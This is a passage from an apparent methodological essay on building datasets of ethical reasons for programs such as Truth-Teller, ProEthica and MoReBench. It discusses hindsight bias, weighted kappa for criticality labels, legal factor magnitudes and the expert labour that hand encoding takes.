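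Experts who judge a suggested option need to know what the agent knew at the time. A model given a finished case also has access to the outcome, so it can recommend calling the one colleague who turned out to have the answer. Some suggestions also differ less from the original options than they appear to. If Victor asks an experienced colleague to supervise the work, he still has to decide whether to tell the client why a second lawyer is involved. A fair test would mix the models' suggestions with those of experienced lawyers, hide who wrote each one, and show the experts only the facts Victor had before he chose.

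Finding an alternative also creates work, because nobody has ruled on it. Suppose a board ruled that Terry must tell the league about his over-age player, and a program later adds that he could have spoken to Sammie's parents first. The board ranked telling above silence. Perhaps it would also have rejected talking to the parents first, or it may never have considered that option. A learner that treats every unmentioned option as rejected will infer far too much from the ruling.

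The number of comparisons also grows with the number of alternatives. Two options need one comparison, but ProEthica listed five alternatives that the engineer in Case 24-2 had not pursued. Together with what he did, that makes six options and 15 pairs to compare, each with its own reasons. An encoder would do better to keep the two or three alternatives that a sensible person might have chosen.

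### How much is at stake

Criticality needs a different measure of agreement, because some mistakes are worse than others. Suppose two encoders label 100 reasons as average, serious or life-critical. Each uses the three labels 60, 30 and 10 times, and they agree on 80 reasons. Ordinary kappa is 0.63 wherever the 20 disagreements fall. *Weighted* kappa counts a disagreement between "average" and "life-critical" as two steps and the others as one:

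$$\kappa_w = 1 - \frac{\text{observed average distance}}{\text{average distance expected by chance}}$$

With these proportions, the distance expected by chance is 0.66 steps.

| Where the 20 disagreements fall | Kappa | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|
| All between average and serious | 0.63 | 0.70 |
| All between average and life-critical | 0.63 | 0.39 |

In the second row, the encoders never agree that a reason is life-critical, but the ordinary figure would not show this. Such disagreement would be disastrous for Truth-Teller, because the life-critical label can determine whether the program compares two dilemmas at all.

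Legal researchers have begun to automate the nearest counterpart of these labels. After their work on discovering factors, Gray and colleagues turned to magnitudes in *Generating Legal Arguments with Automatically Identified Factor Magnitudes*, which Pitt Law lists among the papers from the 2025 conference on artificial intelligence and law in Chicago. Earlier programs could detect a factor but not how strongly it was present. The new method has a language model judge the magnitude from a few worked examples, with or without definitions from WordNet, a large electronic dictionary. The definitions presumably help the model place "fidgety" below "frantic".

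The researchers also use the magnitudes to construct arguments. Suppose a court allowed police to detain a driver who was shaking so badly that he could not hold his licence, and an officer now relies on that precedent to detain a driver who only avoided eye contact. The cases match if the program records both drivers simply as "nervous". But if it records the magnitudes, the second driver's lawyer can argue that he was much less nervous and that the precedent does not support the stop.

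This improves on yes-or-no factors, but moral gravity also depends on what a fact is likely to cause, how bad that would be, and for whom. A company may lose everything by showing a secret formula to two competitors, but loses nothing by showing the outside of its factory to two thousand schoolchildren. Losing €1,000 may be trivial for Victor's client or may lead to him losing his home, and a program could extract the amount perfectly without having any information about his rent.

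The wording of a decision can also be a poor guide to the stakes. A board that has decided to condemn an engineer has reason to call the danger "grave", while one that has decided to excuse him may call a similar danger "remote", so labels taken from these descriptions would partly reflect the verdict. A program trained on them would appear to predict decisions well from the stakes, but it would fail on a new case, whose stakes no board has yet described. Taking the stakes from the parties' original accounts would reduce this problem, although each party exaggerates in its own favor.

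In *MoReBench*, experts gave each criterion a weight from −3 to +3 for how much it matters to a good answer. These weights don't measure criticality, but they have the same weakness as Truth-Teller's "average", because the experts chose a few labels much more often than the others. Of the weights, 33 per cent are +3 and nearly 46 per cent are +2, so a program that always answered "+2" would be right almost half the time.

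### What hand-written reasons cost

Hand encoding still takes a lot of expert work. *MoReBench* contains 1,000 scenarios and 23,018 criteria, written by 53 experts. About 64 per cent of the experts have a doctorate, and the rest have relevant professional experience. Every scenario has at least 20 criteria. A second expert could edit or add to each scenario's list, and the research team then reviewed it.

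If the experts had shared the writing equally, each would have written about 434 criteria for 19 scenarios. If each list took two hours to write and one to review, the whole set would take 3,000 hours, or nearly two years of full-time work for one person. These times are guesses, but even half that would be a lot of work for scenarios that average 195 words. A court opinion can be fifty times as long, and Fungwacharakorn and colleagues point out that a program usually needs many past cases.

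The second review improves the lists, but it doesn't measure agreement, because the reviewer starts from the first expert's work. Having two experts write their lists separately would take more work, but it would show how many reasons each had missed. A random sample of the collection would be enough. If two people independently code 200 random entries and disagree on 20 of them, the disagreement rate for the whole collection is probably between 6 and 14 per cent. At five minutes an entry, coding the sample would take each person about 17 hours.
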